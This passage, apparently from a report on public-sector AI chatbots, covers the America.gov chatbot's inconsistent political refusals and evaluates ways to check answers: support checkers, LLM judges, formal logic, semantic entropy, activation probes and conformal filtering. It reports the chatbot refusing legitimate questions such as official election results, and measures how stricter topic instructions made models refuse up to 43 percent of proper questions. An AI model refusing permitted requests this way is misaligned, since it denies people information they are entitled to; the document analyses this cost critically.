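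Reporters immediately asked the chatbot about politics. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes answers that contradicted the president. The chatbot said that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election, and that recent global warming came largely from human emissions. It also answered requests much further from government services. *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* (Dent, 2026) describes how it would write a version of the poem that ends the video game Minecraft and then deny having done so.

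The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions.

The next morning the chatbot's responses were inconsistent. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it refused questions about the election, the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Barack Obama's birthplace, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won the election. Rewording a question sometimes changed the response. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from the launch. The chatbot also continued to answer some political questions. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking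 Trump* (2026) reports that on the same day it refused a question about election fraud but rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

It is not publicly known whether anyone changed the chatbot, or who did. The headline of Weissert (2026), *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, attributes the refusals to the White House, but the article reports only that the answers changed. The White House told reporters that the site "will continue to be updated" and did not explain the refusals. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails.

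David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that the cause could be harmless. When a question is close to what the model treats as too political, the model may answer or refuse by chance, and Gemini and Grok may treat the question differently. The site also reuses some answers for up to two hours, so a single chance refusal could look like a new policy. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation for AI evaluation, agreed that chance could be the cause, but said the guardrails might also be steering answers towards the views of the president or his party.

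The refusals covered several topics, used similar words and came within hours of embarrassing answers, so a new instruction is a more likely explanation than chance. But the old answers returned a day later, which is harder to explain that way unless somebody withdrew the instruction. A dated record of every change to the system prompt and filters would probably settle the matter, but the public has no access to one.

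The chatbot also refused legitimate questions. It told Lotz that it answered only questions about government services and "official information", and that this did not include election results. But the National Archives, a federal agency, publishes the electoral votes for every presidential election.

### What tighter limits cost

Lei and colleagues measured this cost. They tried to tighten the limits on their chatbots by adding an instruction after each question. One version told the model to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding. The other told it to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, was as follows:

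| Instruction after the question | Disguised off-topic questions answered | Proper questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 3% |
| Simplify the question first | 29% | 18% |
| Focus on the system prompt | 6% | 43% |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many off-topic questions people ask. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 questions are off-topic but look proper. With no added instruction, the chatbot answers 63 of the off-topic questions and refuses about 330 proper ones. With the strictest instruction, it answers 6 off-topic questions and refuses about 4,300 proper ones. For each off-topic answer the agency prevents, the chatbot refuses about 70 more proper questions. The people it refuses then have to telephone or guess, or they may ask a commercial chatbot that has no such limits.

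Instructing other models to focus on the system prompt caused far fewer refusals of proper questions. Llama-3.3 70B went from answering 96 percent of the disguised questions to 15 percent, while its refusals of proper questions rose only from 0.4 to 1.7 percent. GPT-5 went from answering 37 percent of the disguised questions to 27 percent, and its refusals of proper questions rose from 1 to about 2 percent. But in Hindi, the same instruction made Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refuse 81 percent of the proper questions, up from 33 percent. An agency therefore has to measure both kinds of error with its own model, in every language it serves, and again whenever it changes the limits.

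## What can automated checks against source documents catch?

An agency that cannot verify a model's answers before deployment can still have software check each one before the citizen reads it. This software, called a checker, accepts, flags or blocks the answer. Suppliers sell several kinds of checker as "guardrails", and some of them do not test whether an answer is correct.

A content classifier estimates how likely a text is to belong to an unwanted category, such as insults, sexual content or medical advice. The wrong "No" to the student with the weekend job passes because it is polite and stays on the subject of housing allowance, while a correct answer about support for victims of sexual violence might be blocked. According to *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a guide from Amazon's cloud company AWS, the product's content filters and topic policies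 only block or allow text, and a separate component checks facts. If a supplier reports that 99.9 percent of answers passed the guardrails, the agency learns nothing about their correctness unless one of the guardrails compares answers with sources.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A support check tests whether the documents supplied to the model support what it wrote. If they support every claim, the answer is grounded, but it can still be false because the documents may be wrong. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defends testing for support rather than truth by arguing that a RAG system is only meant to answer from the passages it is given.

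Suppose the student also mentions that the job pays 150 euros a month. The search again finds only the page about changes in income, and the model writes: "No. You only need to report a rise in income of more than 200 euros a month, and you must do so within 14 days." A typical check has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "No" becomes "A recipient whose income rises by 150 euros a month does not have to report it." The limit and the deadline become two more claims.
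2. Software pairs each claim with passages, either those that the chatbot used or new ones that it searches for.
3. The checker classifies each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered. The passage gives the 200-euro limit, so it supports the first two claims. It contains no deadline, so it does not cover the third.
4. Software applies a rule that the agency has chosen. For example, it might release the answer if every claim has support, return it to the model for revision if a claim is not covered, and block it if the passage contradicts a claim.

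Here the model deletes the invented deadline, and the revised answer passes the second check. The student receives "No. You only need to report a rise in income of more than 200 euros a month." This answer is still wrong, and the mistake will cost the student money.

It is hard to choose how much source text to check a claim against at once. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) explains that a model checking a claim against all the passages together may overlook a subtle contradiction, while a check against one passage at a time may miss evidence in the others.

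### Small trained checkers

*MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a small model can do the third step about as well as a large one. Labelled examples of real errors are scarce, so the researchers used GPT-4 to generate training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when combined, and then a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving one sentence out gave a similar document that no longer supported the claim. The researchers trained a model with 770 million parameters on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an older dataset. The model scores each claim against a document from 0 to 1, and a claim counts as supported if its score is above 0.5.

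The checker MiniCheck was tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims, mostly written by language models, that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50 percent. MiniCheck scored 74.7 percent and GPT-4 75.3 percent, but checking the 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and 107 dollars with GPT-4. Splitting sentences into single facts before checking them did not clearly improve the scores.

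When there are several documents, MiniCheck accepts a claim if any one of them supports it. This is a poor rule for benefits law. Even if the search had found both the page with the 200-euro limit and the page with the exception for students, MiniCheck would have approved the "No" based on the first page alone.

Scores have risen slowly since then. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe their company's checker, which combines the verdicts of three models. It scored 79.5 percent on the current version of the benchmark in November 2026, level with the best single model. Two of its three models, used alone, accepted about 89 percent of the supported claims but missed about a third of the unsupported ones. None of the leading systems exceeded 61 percent on answers to questions written by specialists.

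Errors in the benchmark explain part of the shortfall. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 collections, including those in LLM-AggreFact, and found that 9 percent were ambiguous and 7 percent had the wrong label. They warn against applying these shares to the full collections. On the cleaned data, OpenAI's o1 did best, scoring 88.7 on macro F1, a measure similar to balanced accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored 81.2. It came fairly close to o1 on simpler claims but fell behind on claims that required several steps of reasoning, scoring 75 against o1's 85 on one collection and 59 against 75 on another. Checking an answer that depends on a rule on one page and an exception on another requires that kind of reasoning.

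Results for the same checker can differ greatly between studies. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that the larger MiniCheck scored 50 percent on scientific claims, no better than guessing. Seo and colleagues reported a score of 89.8 for it on a sample from the same dataset. The studies used different measures and samples, but that hardly explains such a large gap. An agency would therefore do well to test a checker on its own pages and answers. A Finnish agency has another reason to do so, because MiniCheck was trained only on English data.

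### Language models as judges

Instead of a small trained checker, an agency can use a second language model prompted to do the check. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. On 495 claims, their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 73.3 percent for Jev. That score does not show the difference that matters most to an agency, which is that GPT-6 Astra let through 14 percent of the unsupported claims and Jev let through 23 percent.

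Checking a thousand claims cost $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and about 5 cents with Jev. At those rates, checking an answer with 18 claims costs about 16 cents with GPT-6 Astra and a tenth of a cent with Jev. The more expensive judge may well be worth it for advice about people's rights.

Other judges err by being too strict. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) altered about 60 percent of the claims in a long report with citations, for instance by calling a Taylor series a finite sum when it was infinite in the source. Eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected 86 to nearly 100 percent of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration. They also rejected 18 to 47 percent of the claims that the sources did support. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict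 accuracy.

The detection figures are probably high partly because the researchers planted the errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a checker that reached an F1 score of 99.6 percent on answers that a model had falsified on request. On errors that models had made without being asked to, the same method scored 66 to 67 percent. Every checker they tried also did worse on sources longer than 5,000 characters, which is a page or two of an official guide.

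FaithBench, a set of summaries of 75 articles, is harder still, because its makers chose articles on which existing checkers had disagreed. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, found that small checkers and judges without examples scored between 50 and 69 percent in balanced accuracy. When the judge was also given nine other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84 percent. It flagged 322 of 396 bad summaries (81 percent) and 27 of 203 sound ones (13 percent). An agency could have staff mark errors in answers to its most common questions and give the marked answers to a judge, but it would have no such examples for a new question.

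### How many flags are real errors

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. Suppose a checker has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, which is slightly better overall than o3-mini with its annotated examples. The agency runs it on 10,000 answers:

| | 10% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
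|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Right answers flagged | 900 | 990 |
| All flags | 1,700 | 1,070 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 47% | about 7% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 200 | 20 |

If w is the share of wrong answers, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

```
share of flags that are real errors = d·w / (d·w + f·(1 − w))
```

The checker performs equally well in both columns, but a smaller share of its flags are correct in the second because there are many more right answers to flag by mistake. An agency that improves its chatbot therefore makes its checker's flags less reliable. Hobbs and Hinson note that flags on true statements waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

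Real data show a similar pattern. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge caught 86 percent of the bad answers, but only 48 percent of the answers it flagged were bad. Their figures imply that about 18 percent of all the answers were bad and that the judge flagged about a fifth of the good ones. If only 1 percent had been bad and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, about 4 percent of the flagged answers would have been bad.

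The number of flags is also a misleading estimate of the number of errors. In the first column the checker flags 17 percent of the answers although 10 percent are wrong, and in the second it flags 10.7 percent although 1 percent are wrong. An agency that has measured both rates on answers marked by people can correct for this:

```
w = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)
```

For the first column, this gives (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10 percent. Published hallucination rates have the same problem when an automated checker counts the hallucinations. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported material to between 6.5 and 19.2 percent of their summaries. Tamber and colleagues report that Vectara has used its own checker to compile such rankings, so some of the counted hallucinations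 may be false alarms.

The error rate for claims also differs from the error rate for whole answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) studied answers about the EU's data protection regulation. The best system, which used GPT-5, made about 18 claims per answer. On average, 1.5 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20 percent of the answers contained at least one such claim. If the errors had been spread randomly across claims, about 24 percent of the answers would have contained one (1 − 0.985¹⁸).

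False alarms add up in the same way. If a checker accepts 89 percent of supported claims, as the two fast models in GauntletScore did, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 18 claims, all supported, has only a 12 percent chance of passing without a flag. To flag no more than 10 percent of such answers, the checker would have to wrongly reject no more than 0.6 percent of supported claims. Benchmarks contain many difficult claims, so a checker will presumably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary advice. But an agency that buys a checker based on its per-claim rates may be surprised by how many answers it stops.

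### Moving the threshold

A checker that gives scores lets the agency decide how much support a claim needs. A higher threshold catches more wrong answers and flags more right ones. The rates below are invented, again for 10,000 answers of which 1,000 are wrong:

| Setting | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 3% | 270 | 400 |
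| Middle | 80% | 10% | 900 | 200 |
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 2,700 | 50 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting stops 200 more wrong answers but adds 630 false alarms, or about three for each error stopped. Moving from middle to strict stops another 150 but adds 1,800 false alarms, or twelve for each error stopped. The strict setting is worth using only if a wrong answer does more than twelve times as much harm as a false alarm. The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged answer. If an official reviews it, the answer is delayed and the official spends a few minutes on it, but if the software blocks it, someone is denied a correct answer.

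The choice is often coarser than the table suggests. Most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, according to *MiniCheck*, so a small change in the threshold has little effect. A language model that only answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust. Do Rosario and Atef could not get probabilities from GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's interface does not provide them for that model. Without a threshold, an operator can still reword the prompt or combine several judges. GauntletScore, for example, counts a contradiction only if two of its models agree. In a sample of about 3,000 claims, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model alone, but caught 2 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

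### Errors that a support check passes

No threshold helps with errors that the documents supplied to the checker do not reveal:

- **Outdated or mistaken sources.** If a page still gives an old reporting limit, the checker approves the old figure and flags the new one.
- **Omitted exceptions.** The check begins with the claims in the answer. If a passage contains the exception for students and the answer leaves it out, there is no claim to compare with that sentence.
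- **Passages that the search did not retrieve.** The checker usually receives the same passages as the chatbot, so it lacks the same page. A new search for each claim might find it, but the claim about the 200-euro limit will probably lead back to the page on income.
- **True statements that do not fit the person.** An accurate account of what people on unemployment benefit must report has full support in the agency's pages, even when the question came from a student.

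An agency could also check in the opposite direction, by listing the conditions in the passages and testing whether the answer mentions each one. This could catch an omitted exception if the search had retrieved the passage that states it. But official pages contain many conditions that do not apply to the person asking, so the check would also flag many good answers for leaving them out.

A support check is also designed to reject true statements that the source document does not back up. Do Rosario and Atef point out that LLM-AggreFact counts such statements as unsupported. This rule suits an agency that wants its chatbot to add nothing to official guidance.

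### Translating rules into logic

In August 2025 Amazon released a checker that translates an organisation's rules, along with each question and answer, into formal logic, then computes whether the answer follows from the rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates it on a bank's conditions for mortgages.

Somebody first has to define variables, such as the applicant's credit score and down payment, and state how the rules connect them. A language model extracts a draft from a policy document. Staff then correct it and try it on sample questions and answers. For the housing allowance, the whole policy might be one rule:

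```
must_report ⇔ housing_allowance
              and (income_rise > 200
                   or (student_grant and income_rise > 0))
```

When the student asks about a job that pays 150 euros, a language model turns the message into housing_allowance = true and income_rise = 150, and the chatbot's "No" into must_report = false. The program then looks for a case that fits the rule and makes the answer true, and for another that fits the rule and makes the answer false. Because the conversation gives no value for student_grant, it finds both. The answer is true for a person without a grant and false for a person with one. Amazon calls such an answer "satisfiable", meaning that it is right only under some assumption. An answer that is right in every case is "valid", and one that contradicts the rules is "invalid".

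This is an advantage over a support check, which approved the same "No". The chatbot could use the result to ask the student about other benefits. But the program gets this right only because the rule includes the exception. If whoever wrote the policy had read only the page about income, the rule would be "must_report ⇔ housing_allowance and income_rise > 200", and the program would mark the wrong answer as valid. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also points out, for AI agents, that software enforcing a policy cannot restore a condition that the policy's writers left out.

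Finding such gaps is hard for people too. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had people review changes to formal rules about who may use a cloud system. On the hardest task, they were right 39 percent of the time, and 93 percent when a tool gave them a precise, readable summary. AWS has since added tools that help customers improve a policy, and acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the policy is defined.

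A language model also translates each message into logic, and may misread a phrase such as "got a saturday job". The logic covers only what has a variable. In AWS's example, the program might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service supports only American English.

Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99 percent "at detecting correct responses" in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The figure is a maximum, and it is not a detection rate for wrong responses. The launch post does not describe the test behind it. An agency would still have to measure how often the checks accept wrong answers and reject correct ones under its own policy.

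### Why Lean can settle a proof

Checking by logic is much more conclusive in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now language models, write proofs that a computer can check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author states the theorem in Lean, where "even", "sum" and "number" have exact definitions, and then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true, however unreliable the model that wrote it. Failed attempts do no harm, because the kernel rejects them.

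This works because the formal statement of the theorem completely specifies what the proof must show. A person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem, but only once, by reading a few lines. Advice on benefits has no such specification, which is also why no one can prove before launch that the advice will be correct.

Lean can still help check compliance with written rules. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a written policy into a formal specification. It also writes a program that checks compliance and a Lean proof that the program matches the specification. A person has to confirm that the specification matches the written policy. The paper gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check reliably. A fixed reporting limit is far easier to formalise, so an agency could reasonably start with rules about amounts and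 dates.

### The time a check takes

The user has to wait for the complete answer and then for the check. Amazon's logic checks do not work on partial answers, and they take longer as a policy gains variables. Checking an answer claim by claim can also require many checks. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography, and running them in parallel saves time but does not reduce the computation.

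Revision takes longer still, because the model has to write a new answer and the checker has to check it. If writing takes six seconds and checking three, an answer that fails once arrives after 18 seconds instead of nine. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, a tenth of the people whose first answer was right would wait that long unnecessarily. An agency could show the answer immediately and correct it if the check fails, but by then the student may have read the "No" and closed the window.

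## Can an error be detected without a source to check against?

When the agency's pages give no reporting deadline, a support check can show that the model's "within 14 days" is unsupported, but not that it is wrong. Other methods estimate from the model's own behaviour how likely an answer is to be wrong. They catch many errors that come from guessing but do badly on errors the model repeats every time.

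### Sampling the same question ten times

A model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same question. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations and detect them by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024).

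Software puts the question to the model several times with sampling switched on. The wording will differ even when the meaning does not, so a language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question asks for the capital of France. The semantic entropy is then:

```
SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) · ln P(Cᵢ)
```

Cᵢ is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(Cᵢ) is its probability. If the provider does not reveal token probabilities, the share of sampled answers in the group works about as well.

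Suppose a chatbot is asked "How soon do I have to report my new job?" ten times and answers 14 days five times, a month three times and immediately twice. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, 0.33 if nine agreed and one differed, and 2.30 if all ten differed. An agency could, for example, have the chatbot decline to answer whenever the entropy exceeds 0.5.

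The grouping can go wrong. In one case it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and so treated a correct answer as uncertain. Long answers are harder to group because two of them may agree on some points and differ on others. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions for each claim to answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. With two questions per claim, checking an 18-claim biography would take 108 new answers.

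Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning.

The models dated from 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. A RAG chatbot, which answers from retrieved documents, should therefore confabulate less, and a larger share of its remaining errors may be of kinds this method does not detect.

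### Probes that read the model's activations

A language model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the model is making something up. The probe must be trained on labelled examples.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had models write long answers full of details. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. Their simplest probe computes:

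```
p = σ(w · h + b)
```

Here h is the list of activations for one token, taken near the model's last layer. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. The probe runs while the model is writing, so it adds almost no delay and can stop an answer before it is finished.

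On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, this probe scored 0.87. A stronger version, which also involves training small additions to the model, scored 0.90, and semantic entropy scored 0.71. When each method was set to wrongly flag 10 percent of the sound details, the stronger probe caught 72 percent of the invented ones and semantic entropy caught 39 percent.

The researchers did not consider this good enough. When they used probes to make models decline risky factual questions, meaningfully reducing wrong answers also eliminated about half of the right ones. Labelling errors are part of the problem. In a test with planted errors, the labelling method found 81 percent of them but also marked 16 percent of the unchanged details as false. The probes are also meant to detect invented details, but many errors connect real things in a false way. An error such as "Students on housing allowance can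 ignore the reporting rule" contains no invented name, date or number.

An agency that rents its model, and so cannot access the activations, could pass the finished answer through an open model with a probe attached. Obeso and colleagues found that probes typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when applied to another model's text, though they performed less well on text from larger models.

A probe can also respond to features that happen to accompany errors in its training data, such as answer length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on other collections. With ordinary right-or-wrong labels, a probe for the small model Gemma-2-2b scored 0.77 on trivia but only 0.54 on questions about obscure people and things.

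To remove such shortcuts, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to judge whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers came with either word equally often, so length alone no longer helped. The score on the obscure questions rose to 0.65. Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the new probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on one unfamiliar collection and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. An agency would therefore need to test a probe on its own questions, and probably train it on them too.

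### Stated confidence and other cheap signals

It takes far less work to ask the model how sure it is. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared this with 15 other detectors on 17 datasets, using the same generated answers for all of them. Below are the AUROC ranges for question answering across four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

| Signal | What it requires | AUROC |
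|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states | Text only | 0.62–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples | Repeated answers and token probabilities | 0.59–0.66 |
| Perplexity, or how improbable the answer's tokens were on average | Token probabilities | 0.67–0.76 |
| Probability of "False" when the model judges its own answer | Token probabilities | 0.68–0.77 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers | Activations and labels | 0.74–0.81 |

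Stated confidence is a weak signal, which fits the earlier finding that common tests reward models for guessing. More surprisingly, semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on all four models, although perplexity needs only one answer. Repeated sampling also consistently took the most computation. An agency with access to token probabilities could start with the signals that need only one answer, and add repeated sampling only if it improves detection on the agency's own questions.

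Even the best method in the table misses many errors. An AUROC of 0.81 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the right answer is rated riskier about one time in five. When most answers are right, many flags will be false alarms, as with the checkers that compare answers with documents.

### Tests that flatter the detectors

A detector's score also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many studies count an answer as wrong if it shares too few words with a reference answer. This penalises correct answers that are long or differently worded, so a detector that mainly reacts to length can appear to detect falsehoods.

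*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced these labels with the verdicts of a language model, which agreed much better with human judgement. For Mistral-7B on real Google queries, the score for perplexity fell from 0.85 to 0.58. (The paper reports a 45.9 percent drop, but as a share of the original score it is 31 percent.) The score for semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. Simple statistics on answer length did about as well as some sophisticated detectors, or better.

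Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a different flaw in four of the six test collections they examined. The prompts contained both a correct and a false answer. On one of these collections, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers scored 0.98 without access to the model. A detector that reads activations could exploit the same differences in wording.

In the two remaining collections, the models answered prompts that did not include the solution. On one, probes trained on labelled errors reached 0.91, while methods that did not use labels stayed near chance. The other, RAGTruth, tests whether answers are faithful to the passages supplied, and is the collection closest to an agency's chatbot. All 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it.

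OpenHalDet reports much better scores on RAGTruth, 0.70 to 0.78 for SAPLMA, a probe also among the 22. Its models wrote new answers, which a language model labelled, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used experts' labels for 500 examples. Either difference might explain the gap. Until someone determines the cause, an agency cannot use either result to predict how well a probe would work on its own service.

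### Errors that the model repeats

Suppose the agency samples ten answers to the student with the weekend job. Each run uses the same page about income, which lacks the exception for student grants, and all ten answers are "No". The semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if the model were reliably right. Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

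*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect, counting an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. On errors that varied between samples, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and the questions. On self-consistent errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to look safer than right ones, which can happen because right answers sometimes vary between samples and self-consistent errors never do.

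Probes did better, but they were also less accurate on self-consistent errors. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.86 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. The activations evidently contain some sign of a repeated error, though it is weaker than for a varying error.

Larger models still make the errors that repeated sampling misses. Within the Qwen and Llama families, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Suppose a model makes 70 varying and 30 self-consistent errors, and its larger successor makes 20 varying and 30 self-consistent errors. The successor makes half as many errors, but repeated sampling misses 60 percent of them, up from 30 percent.

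Similarly, once a model has invented a detail in a long answer, it may continue consistently with that detail. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in the series. The four models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. If the same holds for an agency's model, a check might flag an invented benefit but pass the invented conditions that follow.

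### Why a detector needs examples of errors

Probes trained on labelled errors did better than most methods without labels. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why labels matter.

In one idealized setup, a detector has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of them is the real world. The detector receives the statements that are true in the real world one at a time. An opponent chooses the order, but every true statement eventually appears. The detector can also check whether the language model produces a given statement. After each step, it outputs a guess about whether the model ever produces a false one.

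The detector succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some finite step onwards. That step may come after ten statements or ten trillion, and the detector need not be able to identify when it has reached that step.

By the theorem, a detector can succeed in the limit on a list of worlds exactly when a program could identify the real world in the limit from the same true statements. Learning theorists have studied this kind of identification since the 1960s as language identification, where a "language" is a set of permitted sentences. Identification is impossible for many simple collections of languages. It requires each language to contain a finite set of examples that no smaller language in the collection also contains. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) restate this requirement, known as Angluin's condition, in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*.

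An invented example shows why this is hard. A benefit either lasts indefinitely or ends after some number of months, and a model answers that it is payable in every month. An opponent gives the detector only true statements, such as "payable in month 1". If nothing beyond month 12 appears for long enough, the detector has to report that the model is wrong about month 13, because otherwise it would miss a real limit. The opponent then supplies "payable in month 13", waits for the detector to report an error again, and supplies month 14. If the benefit never ends, the detector keeps returning to a wrong verdict.

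(The paper's own example uses the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on as its languages, and says that no detector can succeed on them. This is a mistake, since the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the right language. The theorem does not depend on the example.)

Labelled errors make detection possible. Suppose the detector eventually receives every possible statement, marked true or false. It starts with a default verdict of "no hallucinations". If "payable in month 13" arrives marked false, the detector checks whether the model produces this statement and, if so, concludes that the model hallucinates. If the model produces none of the false statements, the default verdict is correct. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable list of worlds.

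The positive result is weaker than it sounds, because the detector in the proof catches an error only after an expert has labelled that exact statement. It does not have to recognise errors it has never seen. The theorem sets no limit on how many labels are needed, and it assumes unlimited computing time and labels without mistakes. Its language model also receives no questions, and the detector's result applies to everything the model can produce rather than to one answer given to one citizen.

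The negative result is also narrow. It rules out a detector that is guaranteed to reach the right verdict eventually, whichever world on the list is real, but not one that catches 80 percent of the wrong answers about housing allowance. The theory gives an agency a reason to keep and label the errors it finds. The paper leaves open how many labeled errors the agency would need and how much mistakes in the labels would matter.

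### Removing claims until the rest are correct

An agency cannot tell from these risk scores alone which threshold gives an acceptable error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold using a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

People first label every claim in n sample answers as correct or incorrect. Each claim also gets a confidence score, such as the share of five resampled answers in which it recurs. For each sample answer, software finds the lowest threshold that removes all the incorrect claims. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks number k:

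```
k = ⌈(n + 1) · (1 − α)⌉
```

α is the share of answers in which the agency will tolerate an error, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled answers and α at 0.1, k is 90. Suppose the 90th threshold is 0.8. The chatbot then deletes every claim that recurs in fewer than four of five resampled answers.

A new answer also has a lowest sufficient threshold, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 sample questions, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th is therefore at least 90 percent, and in that case every claim the filter keeps is correct. This holds however poor the confidence scores are, although the filter has to delete more when they are poor. Mohri and Hashimoto guaranteed 80 to 90 percent correctness on biographies, factual questions and mathematics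 problems while keeping most of the text.

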